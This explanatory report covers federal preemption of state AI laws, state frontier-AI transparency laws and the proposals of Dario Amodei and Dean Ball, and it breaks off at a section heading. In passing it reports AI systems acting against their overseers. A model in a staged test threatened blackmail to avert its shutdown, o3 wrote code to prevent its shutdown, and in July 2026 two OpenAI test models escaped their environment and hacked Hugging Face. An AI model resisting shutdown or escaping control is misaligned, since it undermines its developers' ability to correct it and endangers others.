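# A federal AI transparency standard in place of state laws: the proposals of Dario Amodei and Dean Ball

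## Federal preemption, state AI laws and the ten-year moratorium

Under federal preemption, federal law displaces state law. Preemption has become the main issue in the dispute over who regulates artificial intelligence in the United States. By 2025 most states had passed narrow AI laws, but Congress had passed no general AI statute. In May of that year the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year moratorium on state enforcement of AI laws, with no federal rules in exchange, but the moratorium failed in the Senate.

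As an alternative to the moratorium, Dario Amodei and Dean Ball each proposed federal disclosure rules in exchange for limits on state laws. Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a national requirement that AI developers disclose how they test for danger. Ball, a policy writer, drafted a bill that combined disclosure duties with a three-year limit on certain state laws. The effect of either proposal depends on how preemption works and on what state disclosure laws already require.

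### How federal law displaces state law

The Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. In express preemption, Congress writes a clause that specifies which state laws are overridden. Courts can also infer preemption without such a clause, for example when a company cannot obey both the state and federal rules. The AI proposals rely on express preemption, so which state laws they would override depends largely on the wording of that clause.

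A federal rule can be a floor, which lets states set stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not. Suppose a federal law gave developers 15 days to report a dangerous incident. New York could still require reports within 72 hours if the law were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling.

Preemption clauses usually leave generally applicable law in place, meaning law that does not single out AI, such as negligence, fraud, contract or civil rights law. A lender that discriminates by algorithm, for example, is still subject to civil rights statutes. But such law can still end up regulating AI specifically. A court that hears a negligence claim against an AI developer has to decide what counts as reasonable care in training a model, and other developers will then treat its answer as a rule about AI.

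### The ten-year moratorium

The moratorium was Section 43201(c) of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending package at the center of President Trump's 2025 agenda. For ten years, no state or locality could enforce its own rules "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems", according to the committee text reproduced by the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank that opposed the clause. The phrase "automated decision systems" extended the ban beyond chatbots to software that scores loan applicants or ranks job candidates.

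The House revised the moratorium clause before voting. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the revised clause covered laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI that had entered interstate commerce. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported a new exemption for state laws that impose criminal penalties. The clause also exempted laws whose main purpose was to make AI easier to use, and generally applicable laws that treated AI like comparable technology. The ban still covered most AI-specific duties enforced through civil penalties. The House passed the package on May 22, 2025, by 215 votes to 214.

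The moratorium was part of a budget reconciliation bill, which can pass the Senate with a simple majority but must keep to federal spending and revenue. Senators therefore tied the moratorium to federal funding. Under their text of June 5, states could receive money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, which pays for internet access, only if they did not enforce their AI laws for ten years, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. A state could in principle turn down the money and keep its laws. States could also still pass new AI laws, though the committee's summary called this unlikely if they could not enforce them.

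On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the moratorium. The margin overstates senators' opposition to preemption, because Ted Cruz of Texas, who had led the push for the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clearly lost. Preemption returned in an executive order in December 2025 and in the federal bills of 2026.

Supporters of the moratorium pointed to the number of state and local AI bills. About 1,000 were enacted or pending, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*. A model offered over the internet is available in every state, so its developer has to satisfy every state's law or build to the strictest. "You can't have a patchwork of 50 states," said Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio, as quoted in Fortune (2025). Supporters added that start-ups, unlike large companies, cannot pay lawyers to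 track fifty statutes, and that the resulting delay would help China, whose developers answer to one national government.

Opponents replied that no federal rule would fill the gap. If Congress suspended a state's rule on AI in hiring, job applicants there would be left with whatever older law covered the case. The Center for American Progress read the clause as an attempt to nullify state efforts against harms that were already spreading. Conservatives objected too. In a Fox News opinion piece, *Federal AI power grab could end state protections for kids and workers*, Cochrane (2025) attacked Congress for sidelining state safeguards just as AI began to upend society.

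The patchwork of state laws was also less extensive than the number of bills suggests. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) examined the laws states had enacted in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In 2024, 41 states passed 107 laws relating directly to AI. Twenty-two states banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material or other non-consensual sexual imagery, and seventeen restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure. Many of the other laws only set up study groups or funded research, and little of this legislation governs how developers build models.

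Colorado was the exception, because its AI Act imposed documentation duties, impact assessments and liability on developers whose systems help make "consequential" decisions in areas such as housing and employment. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill, and Texas scaled back its own before passing it. So in mid-2025 the supporters were citing a conflict that they expected but could not yet show.

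### How Congress handled earlier technologies

Congress can still have reason to act when it only expects state laws to conflict. Fu and Phillips-Robins reviewed a century of new technologies and found that Congress tends to preempt after conflicting state laws have begun to multiply but before they become entrenched. They also found that Congress typically does not preempt state law without a federal replacement, and that it rarely takes over an entire policy area.

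Aviation is the clearest example. Military and civilian aircraft flew under separate rules, and several collided. In 1958 Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency and gave it exclusive control of the airspace.

The food industry itself asked for federal preemption on labeling. Many states were considering labeling bills in the late 1980s, and manufacturers feared having to follow different rules in different states. Congress set strict, uniform rules that states could enforce but not change.

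Car emissions rules developed in a similar way. California set the first limits in the early 1960s, and manufacturers called for a national standard only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering their own. Manufacturers had learned that they could tolerate two standards but not more, and in 1967 Congress overrode state emissions rules and let only California seek a waiver.

Congress can move quickly to override a single state's law. In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Other states had similar bills pending, and experts broadly agreed that the food posed no added risk. Less than a month after Vermont's law took effect, President Obama signed a federal law that barred state labeling rules and replaced them with a far weaker standard.

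Medicines and nuclear power came under federal regulation because few states had the expertise to staff an agency like the Food and Drug Administration or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

The closest parallel to the moratorium is the airline deregulation of 1978, when Congress cut back federal economic regulation of airlines and barred states from regulating their rates, routes and services. Federal aviation safety rules stayed in place, whereas AI had no comparable federal rules when the moratorium was proposed.

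The moratorium may also have had a constitutional problem. Fu and Phillips-Robins read the Supreme Court as holding that Congress cannot bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates the private actors involved. The leading case is *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), in which the Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to authorize sports betting. The moratorium might have survived this rule, however. In *Murphy*, the Court treated the 1978 airline clause as valid because it gave airlines a federal right to operate free of state rules, and defenders of a moratorium could claim the same right for AI developers. The Senate struck the moratorium, so no court had to decide the question.

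The study draws on selected cases rather than a count of every preemption statute, so "typically" is a judgment. Vermont's example also shows that a federal replacement can be much weaker than the state law it displaces. The history is therefore a reason not to preempt state laws without replacing them, but it does not settle how strong a replacement Congress should provide. The proposals of Amodei and Ball have to be argued on that question.

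Fu and Phillips-Robins thought universal preemption unnecessary for AI in 2025. They saw the strongest case for federal rules in model development, a national industry with large economies of scale. The federal government was also building expertise in that area through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They called transparency rules a sensible place to start. They also warned industry that a single federal regulator would not guarantee light regulation, since critics have long faulted both the Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for slowing innovation.

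### What a transparency law requires: California's SB 53

Later that month, on September 29, 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a transparency law of this kind, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. He had vetoed a broader safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 as the first state law to require standardized safety disclosures from frontier developers.

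The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law is concerned with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

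- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- the model carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- the model escapes the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it tests for and reduces these risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including the capability levels that trigger concern, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company. The company, rather than California, sets the safety level, but it violates the law if it fails to follow its own framework. It can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

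Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report no later than the release of each new frontier model, stating basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of risks from internal use, by default every three months.

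Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers and bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only the state attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold. Frontier developers below the threshold have some of the same duties, but the penalty clause does not apply to them.

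*Trust but Verify*, a second Carnegie report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes the logic as gathering evidence first. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the basis for it, government bodies check the claims, and legislators write later rules with better information. Ball sat on the report's advisory group and has since joined OpenAI.

The approach depends on the state learning of the right incidents, and the first big test went badly. In July 2026 two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of this triggered SB 53, and the public learned of the hack because OpenAI chose to reveal it. This is unsurprising, because under the law a critical safety incident generally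 requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The one exception is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, and even that must materially increase catastrophic risk. The release report did not help either, because it is due only when a model is released.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both California bills, called the law's failure to cover the hack a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In November the state's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*).

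New York and Illinois have copied most of SB 53, including its thresholds and its definition of a critical safety incident, so their laws also have the gap that the July hack exposed. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in its amended form in March 2026, adds ownership disclosures and a state office that can write further rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, goes further by requiring a yearly audit by an independent third party.

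| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Enacted; developer registration from January 1, 2027, safety framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
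| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), sees a common state model emerging. That weakens the argument that state laws of this type form a patchwork, although a developer still faces three regulators and two reporting deadlines. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act, he said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", Capitol News Illinois reported.

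California and New York allow their agencies to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting. Illinois would accept a federal substitute for its whole act, but only one that also requires independent audits. Congress can override all three laws without meeting these conditions, and by its own terms, California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

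## Amodei's proposal: a national transparency standard first

Amodei proposed an alternative to the moratorium in a *New York Times* guest essay on June 5, 2025, while the Senate was considering the clause. He asked Congress for a national disclosure law, which could then replace state laws. Over the next eighteen months, Amodei and Anthropic came to ask Congress for much more than disclosure and to offer less preemption in return.

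### The op-ed of June 2025

The op-ed begins with a test that Anthropic ran on its newest model. According to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*, the model was given access to a user's emails in a staged scenario and learned from them that the user was having an affair and would soon replace it. It threatened to forward the emails to the user's wife unless he called off the shutdown. Amodei also cited tests of competitors' models. OpenAI's o3 had written code to prevent its own shutdown, and Google's Gemini was close to being able to help with cyberattacks, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. He compared such tests to wind-tunnel trials, which expose an aircraft to extreme conditions before anyone flies in it.

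The public knew of these results only because developers and outside testers chose to publish them. *In 10 years, all bets are off* (Edwards, 2025) reports that leading developers had voluntary policies on testing for severe risks, and that Amodei warned companies' incentives to disclose might change as models became more powerful. A company that publishes an embarrassing test result today may stop when doing so could mean losing a major product.

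Amodei wrote that he sympathized with the moratorium's aims of avoiding inconsistent state laws and keeping up with China, but he objected to its length. In a passage quoted by The Hill, he wrote that AI could change the world "fundamentally, within two years; in 10 years, all bets are off". States would have given up their powers over models that nobody in 2025 could describe. He also objected that Congress offered nothing in exchange. Without a federal plan, he wrote, the country would have "the worst of both worlds", with states unable to act and no national policy as a backstop.

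In place of the moratorium, Amodei proposed a federal transparency standard for developers of the most powerful models. They would have to adopt testing policies, which would cover how they test for catastrophic risks and try to reduce them, and publish these policies on their websites. They would also have to tell the public what they had done, in light of the test results, to make a model safe before releasing it. The standard set no minimum level of safety and required no government approval, so a developer that found a serious danger and released the model anyway could have complied by honestly disclosing this.

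Amodei wrote in his op-ed that state laws should focus narrowly on transparency, and that a federal standard, if Congress adopted one, *could* then supersede them. That left the decision to Congress. Edwards preserves this wording, but CryptoSlate's paraphrase makes displacement sound automatic, saying that states pass narrow disclosure rules in the meantime and those rules give way once Congress sets a standard.

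Amodei also didn't specify in the op-ed which state laws the federal standard would replace. Since he had just been discussing state transparency rules, he probably meant that federal disclosure duties would replace only state disclosure duties. But a senator who wanted to displace Colorado's AI Act in exchange for a transparency rule could have cited the same wording.

### Size thresholds and the incumbency objection

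In July 2025 Anthropic turned the idea into a transparency framework that Congress, a state or another country could adopt. It covered only the largest developers, and tentatively suggested defining them by annual revenue on the order of $100 million, or annual research or capital spending on the order of $1 billion. A covered company would have to publish a safety framework addressing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, as well as harm from models that act against their developers' intentions. It would also have to publish a system card with each new model, summarizing the tests, their results and the safeguards. Lying about compliance would be illegal. SB 53, which California enacted two months later with Anthropic's support, has a similar design but a higher revenue threshold.

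Libertarian critics had already attacked the proposal as self-serving. Reason magazine's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market*, a response to the op-ed, urged skepticism whenever the head of an established company asks for regulation. It argued that Amodei's proposal would reduce competition for Anthropic and harm innovation, security and consumers. It also quoted a fellow at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who called the blackmail test "very contrived".

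The test was contrived, as wind-tunnel trials are. It showed what the model could do under pressure but did not estimate how often it would do so in ordinary use. This limitation is a good reason not to treat the result as proof of present danger, but a weaker reason to oppose requiring companies to run such tests and publish the results.

Anthropic answers the charge of self-interest by saying that size thresholds exempt small companies. This answer is largely convincing for disclosure alone. If the paperwork cost $2 million a year, a company at the $100 million cutoff would pay 2 percent of its revenue and one at California's $500 million cutoff would pay 0.4 percent, while a start-up with ten employees would pay nothing.

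The thresholds still leave Anthropic some advantage. It already published most of what the standard would require, so complying would take less new work for Anthropic than for a large rival that published little. A well-funded newcomer could also pass the research-spending threshold before it had sold anything, and established developers have most reason to fear newcomers of that size. But a company that spends $1 billion a year on research can afford to describe its safety tests. The objection is stronger against rules that can delay or block a release, which Anthropic did not propose until 2026.

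### Why Amodei moved beyond transparency

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explained why he had favored transparency and why he now wanted more. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic expected that AI might one day help produce biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but it did not know what form these risks would take or how best to test for them. Detailed rules written then could have created useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Disclosure would provide the evidence for better rules later.

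Amodei's main evidence that this time had come was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities posed risks to banks and critical infrastructure. He expected that biological risks might soon follow. He therefore called for binding regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with mandatory testing by qualified outside parties and government power to block or reverse the release of dangerous models. Axios wrote in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that the proposals went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. It also expected new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

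The essay presents the change as the next step in a plan, and Amodei's 2025 reasoning supports this, since disclosure was always supposed to inform later laws. But by Amodei's own account, the op-ed's federal standard would have been out of date within a year if Congress had enacted it. A preemption clause attached to it would have remained in force until Congress changed it.

### What the Advanced AI Framework requires

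Anthropic published its legislative proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, alongside the essay. The rules would apply to developers that build models taking more than 10^25 computing operations to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A conglomerate with vast sales but a small AI business would be exempt. A laboratory with no revenue would still meet the financial test if it had a $2 billion research budget. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

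| | California SB 53 | Advanced AI Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^25 operations |
| Company size | Over $500 million in annual revenue for most duties | Over $500 million in annual AI revenue, or over $1 billion in annual AI research spending |
| Regular risk reporting | Confidential summary of internal-use risks, by default every three months | Public report on overall risk at least every six months |
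| Outside evaluation | Developer describes the role of any evaluators | At least one independent evaluator, who publishes a review |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 15 days |
| Penalties | At most $1 million per violation | Rise with repeated violations and global revenue |
| Power to stop a release | None | Several options, including bans on new releases |

The duties concern four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Developers would have to certify each year that they follow their own safety frameworks. They would also have to protect their models from theft by outsiders or staff, and hire people to test their defenses by attacking them.

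Within six months of enactment, each developer would have to hire an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, test the most capable models and question the developer about its safeguards. It would then publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the developer's conclusions. Developers might choose the least demanding evaluator, so Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and perhaps assign the best ones at random.

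Anthropic is less definite about the power to stop a model. Under one option, an agency could act if a developer skipped a required report, if the evaluation was inadequate, or if the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards. The remedies would range from fines to a ban on releasing further models and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, the law could require the agency to go to court or forbid it from acting on its own assessment of risk.

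These duties make the incumbency objection stronger than it was in 2025. Anthropic concedes that the field of independent evaluators is not yet mature. If good evaluators are scarce, a newcomer that has just crossed the thresholds may wait longer for one than a company with established relationships, which could delay its product. Random assignment and public funding would reduce this problem, but Anthropic lists both only as possibilities.

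The framework's rules on incidents do not go beyond California law. A federal law that copied the framework's 15-day deadline and displaced state reporting rules would give developers more time than New York and Illinois allow. The framework's definition of a critical safety incident also closely follows SB 53's. Anthropic wrote that definition a month before OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, and it probably would not have covered that incident either.

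### The preemption clause

Under the framework, Congress should preempt state law only if it enacts a "rigorous" regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework" against catastrophic risk. Otherwise, states keep their full authority to legislate. Sunil (2026) reports in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* that Anthropic put this position to Congress directly that month.

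Even a law that met this condition could override state rules only on functions that Congress had expressly taken over, such as catastrophic-risk testing, the licensing of evaluators or closely related reporting. A state law on AI in hiring, for example, would survive. Courts could not infer any broader preemption and would have to resolve ambiguous text in the state's favor.

Compliance would not protect a developer from lawsuits either. If a model passed its evaluation and then helped someone carry out a cyberattack, the victims could still sue the developer for negligence under state law, and the court could not presume from the evaluation that the developer had been careful. Amodei had not addressed this point in the op-ed. The point matters because a company could otherwise accept demanding federal rules in exchange for immunity.

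The condition on strength is hard to apply because Anthropic offers several enforcement options to choose from. Read literally, "the strongest measures" include the power to restrict models already in use, but a legislator could equally argue that any one of the options is enough.

On either reading, though, the condition became stricter. A federal law identical to SB 53 would have been the kind of transparency standard that, in the op-ed, could supersede state laws. It would fail the 2026 test, because SB 53 neither requires independent evaluation nor lets anyone stop a release. It is less clear whether the limits on scope are a change, since they may only spell out what Amodei already meant in 2025 when he spoke of state transparency laws.

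One could defend both positions on the principle that federal law should replace state law only if it is at least as strong. In June 2025 no state had a frontier safety law in force, so a federal disclosure rule would have given up little. A year later, the same rule would have replaced existing duties in California and, soon, in other states.

### The leaked draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would preempt some state AI laws. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of catastrophe, defined by the same casualty and damage thresholds as in SB 53, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as payment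 did not depend on the results. Anthropic said the bill represented the proposals in its framework.

The draft appears weaker than the framework on blocking. The framework's main option required a "significant" risk rather than an imminent one, and also let the agency act when a developer had failed to complete its evaluations. By that standard, Anthropic's own bill was arguably too weak to justify the preemption it contained.

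Safety advocates reacted angrily. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill, and argued that Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns. He said the draft might make it legally harder than before to prevent a dangerous release. Reason had also suspected Anthropic of self-interest, but for seeking rules that were too strict rather than too lax. The safety advocates' charge has firmer support because it rests on the text of a bill.

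Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He called for "scalpel-like" preemption, with common federal standards in areas such as public disclosure of testing and incident reporting. States would keep their laws on child protection and whistleblowers, and their common law on liability. Cimino said the draft included preemption because some members of Congress are reluctant to pass an AI law that does not constrain regulation somewhere.

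Cimino compared the arrangement to federal law on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. But in both fields, a federal agency must approve the plant or device before anyone uses it. Under Anthropic's draft, a developer could release a model unless the Commerce Department persuaded a court to stop it. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected that an evaluator chosen by the developer might be the government's only source of information from inside the company. He did not accept that the draft was a very strong federal standard.

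That phrase comes from Cimino, who said Anthropic had demanded such a standard since 2024 as a condition of preemption. The op-ed doesn't fit this account well, because in it Amodei offered to let a transparency standard supersede state laws, and that standard would mostly have required what leading developers were already doing voluntarily.

Anthropic promised to revise the preemption language. Cimino said the new text would make clearer that states keep an important role in setting standards for independent evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. In June the framework had listed evaluator licensing among the functions Congress might take over, so the company was now offering to leave more to the states.

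### A floor rather than a ceiling

Amodei went further the following month. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and a mechanism for pacing the most advanced models. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI* that the proposal would let the government block a model's training as well as its release.

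In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei writes that any federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. His reason is the urgency of the situation. He also repeats that complying with AI legislation should not shield companies from liability, which should depend on whether they took reasonable care.

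Under both the op-ed and the June framework, a sufficiently good federal law could displace some state rules. In November, however, Amodei asked for a far more demanding federal law and wanted most stricter state rules to survive it. Supporters of preemption would get little in return for their votes, and the proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. The politics may shift in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, but Parekh notes that any bill would still need the signature of a president who has tried to curtail state AI laws.

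The words "primarily" and "most areas" still allow exceptions. Cimino's October statement suggests these might include public disclosure of testing and incident reporting. If Anthropic still wants uniform federal rules in those areas, the state provisions most at risk are the disclosure duties in SB 53 and the laws modeled on it, which Anthropic helped to pass.

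## Ball's draft bill: disclosure duties in exchange for a three-year limit on state laws

Amodei's op-ed left Congress to decide which state laws a transparency standard would displace. Four months later, in October 2025, Dean Ball published a bill that specified them. He wrote it as finished statutory text, so readers can work out from the wording how it would affect a particular state law.

### From the 2024 draft to the common law

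Ball writes the newsletter *Hyperdimensional*. He had recently left a job advising the White House on AI, where he did most of the staff drafting of the administration's AI Action Plan, according to Big Think's *Dean Ball*.

Ball drafted his first preemption bill with Brian Chau and Van Lindberg in 2024, when California was considering SB 1047. It would have preempted state laws of that kind, which the three saw as de facto bans on open research and publishing. States would have kept control over fraud, deepfakes and the use of AI in particular industries, such as medicine. This exception was partly tactical, since Chau's newsletter From the New World predicted that established industries would oppose any change to their existing rules. The draft would also have had courts presume that a user who misused a model and hurt someone was responsible, unless the user could show that the model itself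 had failed.

Ball was then a critic of American tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. His view softened in August 2025, when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had helped their son plan his death. In Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable*, Ball traced much of the case to the model's sycophancy, its habit of telling users what they want to hear. He pointed out that none of the EU's AI Act, Colorado's AI Act or California's two safety bills mentioned sycophancy. Legislators trying to predict the harms of AI had missed this one, but a court could deal with it once it had happened.

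Ball still thought that unchecked lawsuits could crush the American AI industry. He therefore wanted a statute to guide judges, and technical standards of care for models that talk to children or to people in distress.

### The model specification

The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) would require some developers to publish a model specification, a document stating how they intend their models to behave. The duty covers anyone who makes a language model primarily for children. It also covers developers that average at least 25 million monthly active users in the United States over twelve months, if minors may foreseeably use their products.

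The specification must include:

- the model's goals and the principles behind its behavior
- any rules that neither users nor business customers can override
- how the model behaves by default on sensitive topics or without clear instructions
- whose instructions take priority when the developer, a business customer, a user and a connected tool conflict
- how the developer uses the document in training
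- all earlier versions, with the reasons for each change
- an annex on minors, covering age checks, parental controls, test evidence and safeguards against sexual content, self-harm and unlawful contact.

Developers choose their own rules, so a company that wants its chatbot to claim consciousness when a user asks can write that down and comply. Developers must update the document at least once a year and before material changes to the product. They may redact trade secrets and details whose disclosure would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if they justify the redaction and keep a full copy for five years.

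Ball credits the idea of using such documents in policy to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. He also drew on a 2025 executive order against "woke AI" in government, which he had helped draft. In *Be It Enacted*, his companion essay in Hyperdimensional, Ball wrote that many companies already produced a specification but only OpenAI published one.

### The safety framework

Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over the previous 36 months would have to publish a safety framework. That threshold averages $333 million a year, much lower than the $1 billion in a single year that Anthropic has suggested.

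Ball used two companies to explain why he set separate thresholds. Character.AI offered popular companion chatbots but probably spent too little on research to need a safety framework. Parents would still want to know how its chatbots treated children. Safe Superintelligence was spending heavily on research and planned to release nothing until it had built a superintelligence. It had no product whose behavior it could specify, but the public had an obvious interest in how it handled the risks.

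The bill's text matches both examples less closely than the essay suggests. The makers of a companion app with 20 million American users would need neither document if they did not design it primarily for children and spent little on research. A laboratory that crosses the spending threshold has 120 days to publish after its audited accounts first show the crossing. If it crossed in February 2027 and its accounts for that year appeared in April 2028, its framework would be due in August 2028, eighteen months after the crossing.

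The framework must cover twelve topics, most of which also appear in SB 53. They include the capability levels that trigger action, the developer's use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models internally. Ball adds organizational details, such as which executive is accountable and who can authorize a training run. He defines catastrophic risk as involving more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. California's casualty threshold is more than 50. The redaction rules resemble those for the specification.

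The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, would enforce both duties. Failure to publish would count as an unfair or deceptive practice, and the FTC could seek civil penalties and court orders. Developers acting in good faith would have 30 days to fix minor defects. The bill gives state attorneys general no power to enforce it.

### Describing a practice and following it

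Under SB 53, a developer that violates its own safety framework breaks the law. Ball's bill has no such rule. It requires developers to include criteria for halting training or release in their frameworks, but it does not require them to halt when a model meets those criteria.

The FTC could partly fill this gap, because a company that publishes a promise and secretly breaks it may be deceiving its customers. The commission would normally have to show that the promise was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them. That would be difficult with Safe Superintelligence, which had no customers. A developer could also weaken its framework before breaking it. The bill requires a public record of changes to the model specification but not to the safety framework, and it lets each developer decide which changes to a model call for an update.

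The framework must also include commitments to report critical incidents to outsiders, and to report faster where someone may die or be seriously hurt. But the bill names no recipient and sets no deadline. A developer could satisfy the wording by promising to report within 90 days any incident that threatened nobody's life.

However, Ball's definition of an incident is wider than California's. It includes any loss of control over a model that causes property loss, with no minimum amount. The July 2026 hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models might have qualified, although any duty to report it would have come from OpenAI's own framework.

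Amodei's proposal centered on requiring developers to publish the results of their catastrophic-risk tests. Ball's bill requires them only to describe their methods and thresholds, and calls for test evidence only in its annex on minors. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, described the bill's transparency requirements as slightly stronger than those in existing state legislation. They are stronger in one respect, since SB 53 requires no model specification. On catastrophic risk they look weaker, because SB 53 also requires a report with each new frontier model, compliance with the developer's own framework, incident reports by a fixed deadline and protection for whistleblowers.

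### The three-year learning period

In exchange for these disclosures, section 6 of the bill limits state law for three years, which Ball calls a learning period. States could not "adopt or enforce" any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in four subject areas:

- algorithmic pricing, meaning software that sets or recommends prices
- algorithmic discrimination in areas such as employment, housing, credit and health care
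- disclosure mandates, including safety assessments and labels on AI-generated content
- mental health, including compulsive use and the risk of self-harm.

Even in these areas, the bill blocks state laws only to the extent that they regulate how developers build, train, evaluate or release models. State rules for the businesses and people who use AI still apply. Section 6 expires after three years, but the disclosure duties remain. Developers that wanted longer protection would have to go back to Congress, so they would have a reason to bargain again.

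Ball's bill replaces state disclosure laws with a federal rule, and the specification's annex touches on mental health. But the bill also preempts state laws on pricing and discrimination without creating any federal duty in their place. In those two areas, his proposal is a shorter and narrower version of the moratorium.

The word "adopt" may also be unconstitutional, because under *Murphy v. NCAA* Congress cannot forbid state legislatures from passing laws. A court might strike that word and keep "enforce". Defenders of the pricing and discrimination clauses would still have to argue that the bill gives developers a federal right to operate free of state rules.

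Ball's summary of the bill in his essay differs from the text on several points, and some of them could decide a case.

| | Ball's summary | Text of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| What states may not do | Enact certain laws | "Adopt or enforce" them |
| Laws that do not single out AI | Apply to AI as to any other technology | Survive, but a proviso may exclude those that impose duties on model development |
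| Spending that triggers a safety framework | Annual | Total over 36 months |
| Who publishes a model specification | Developers of widely used models | Also any developer of a model primarily for children |

### Four state laws under section 6

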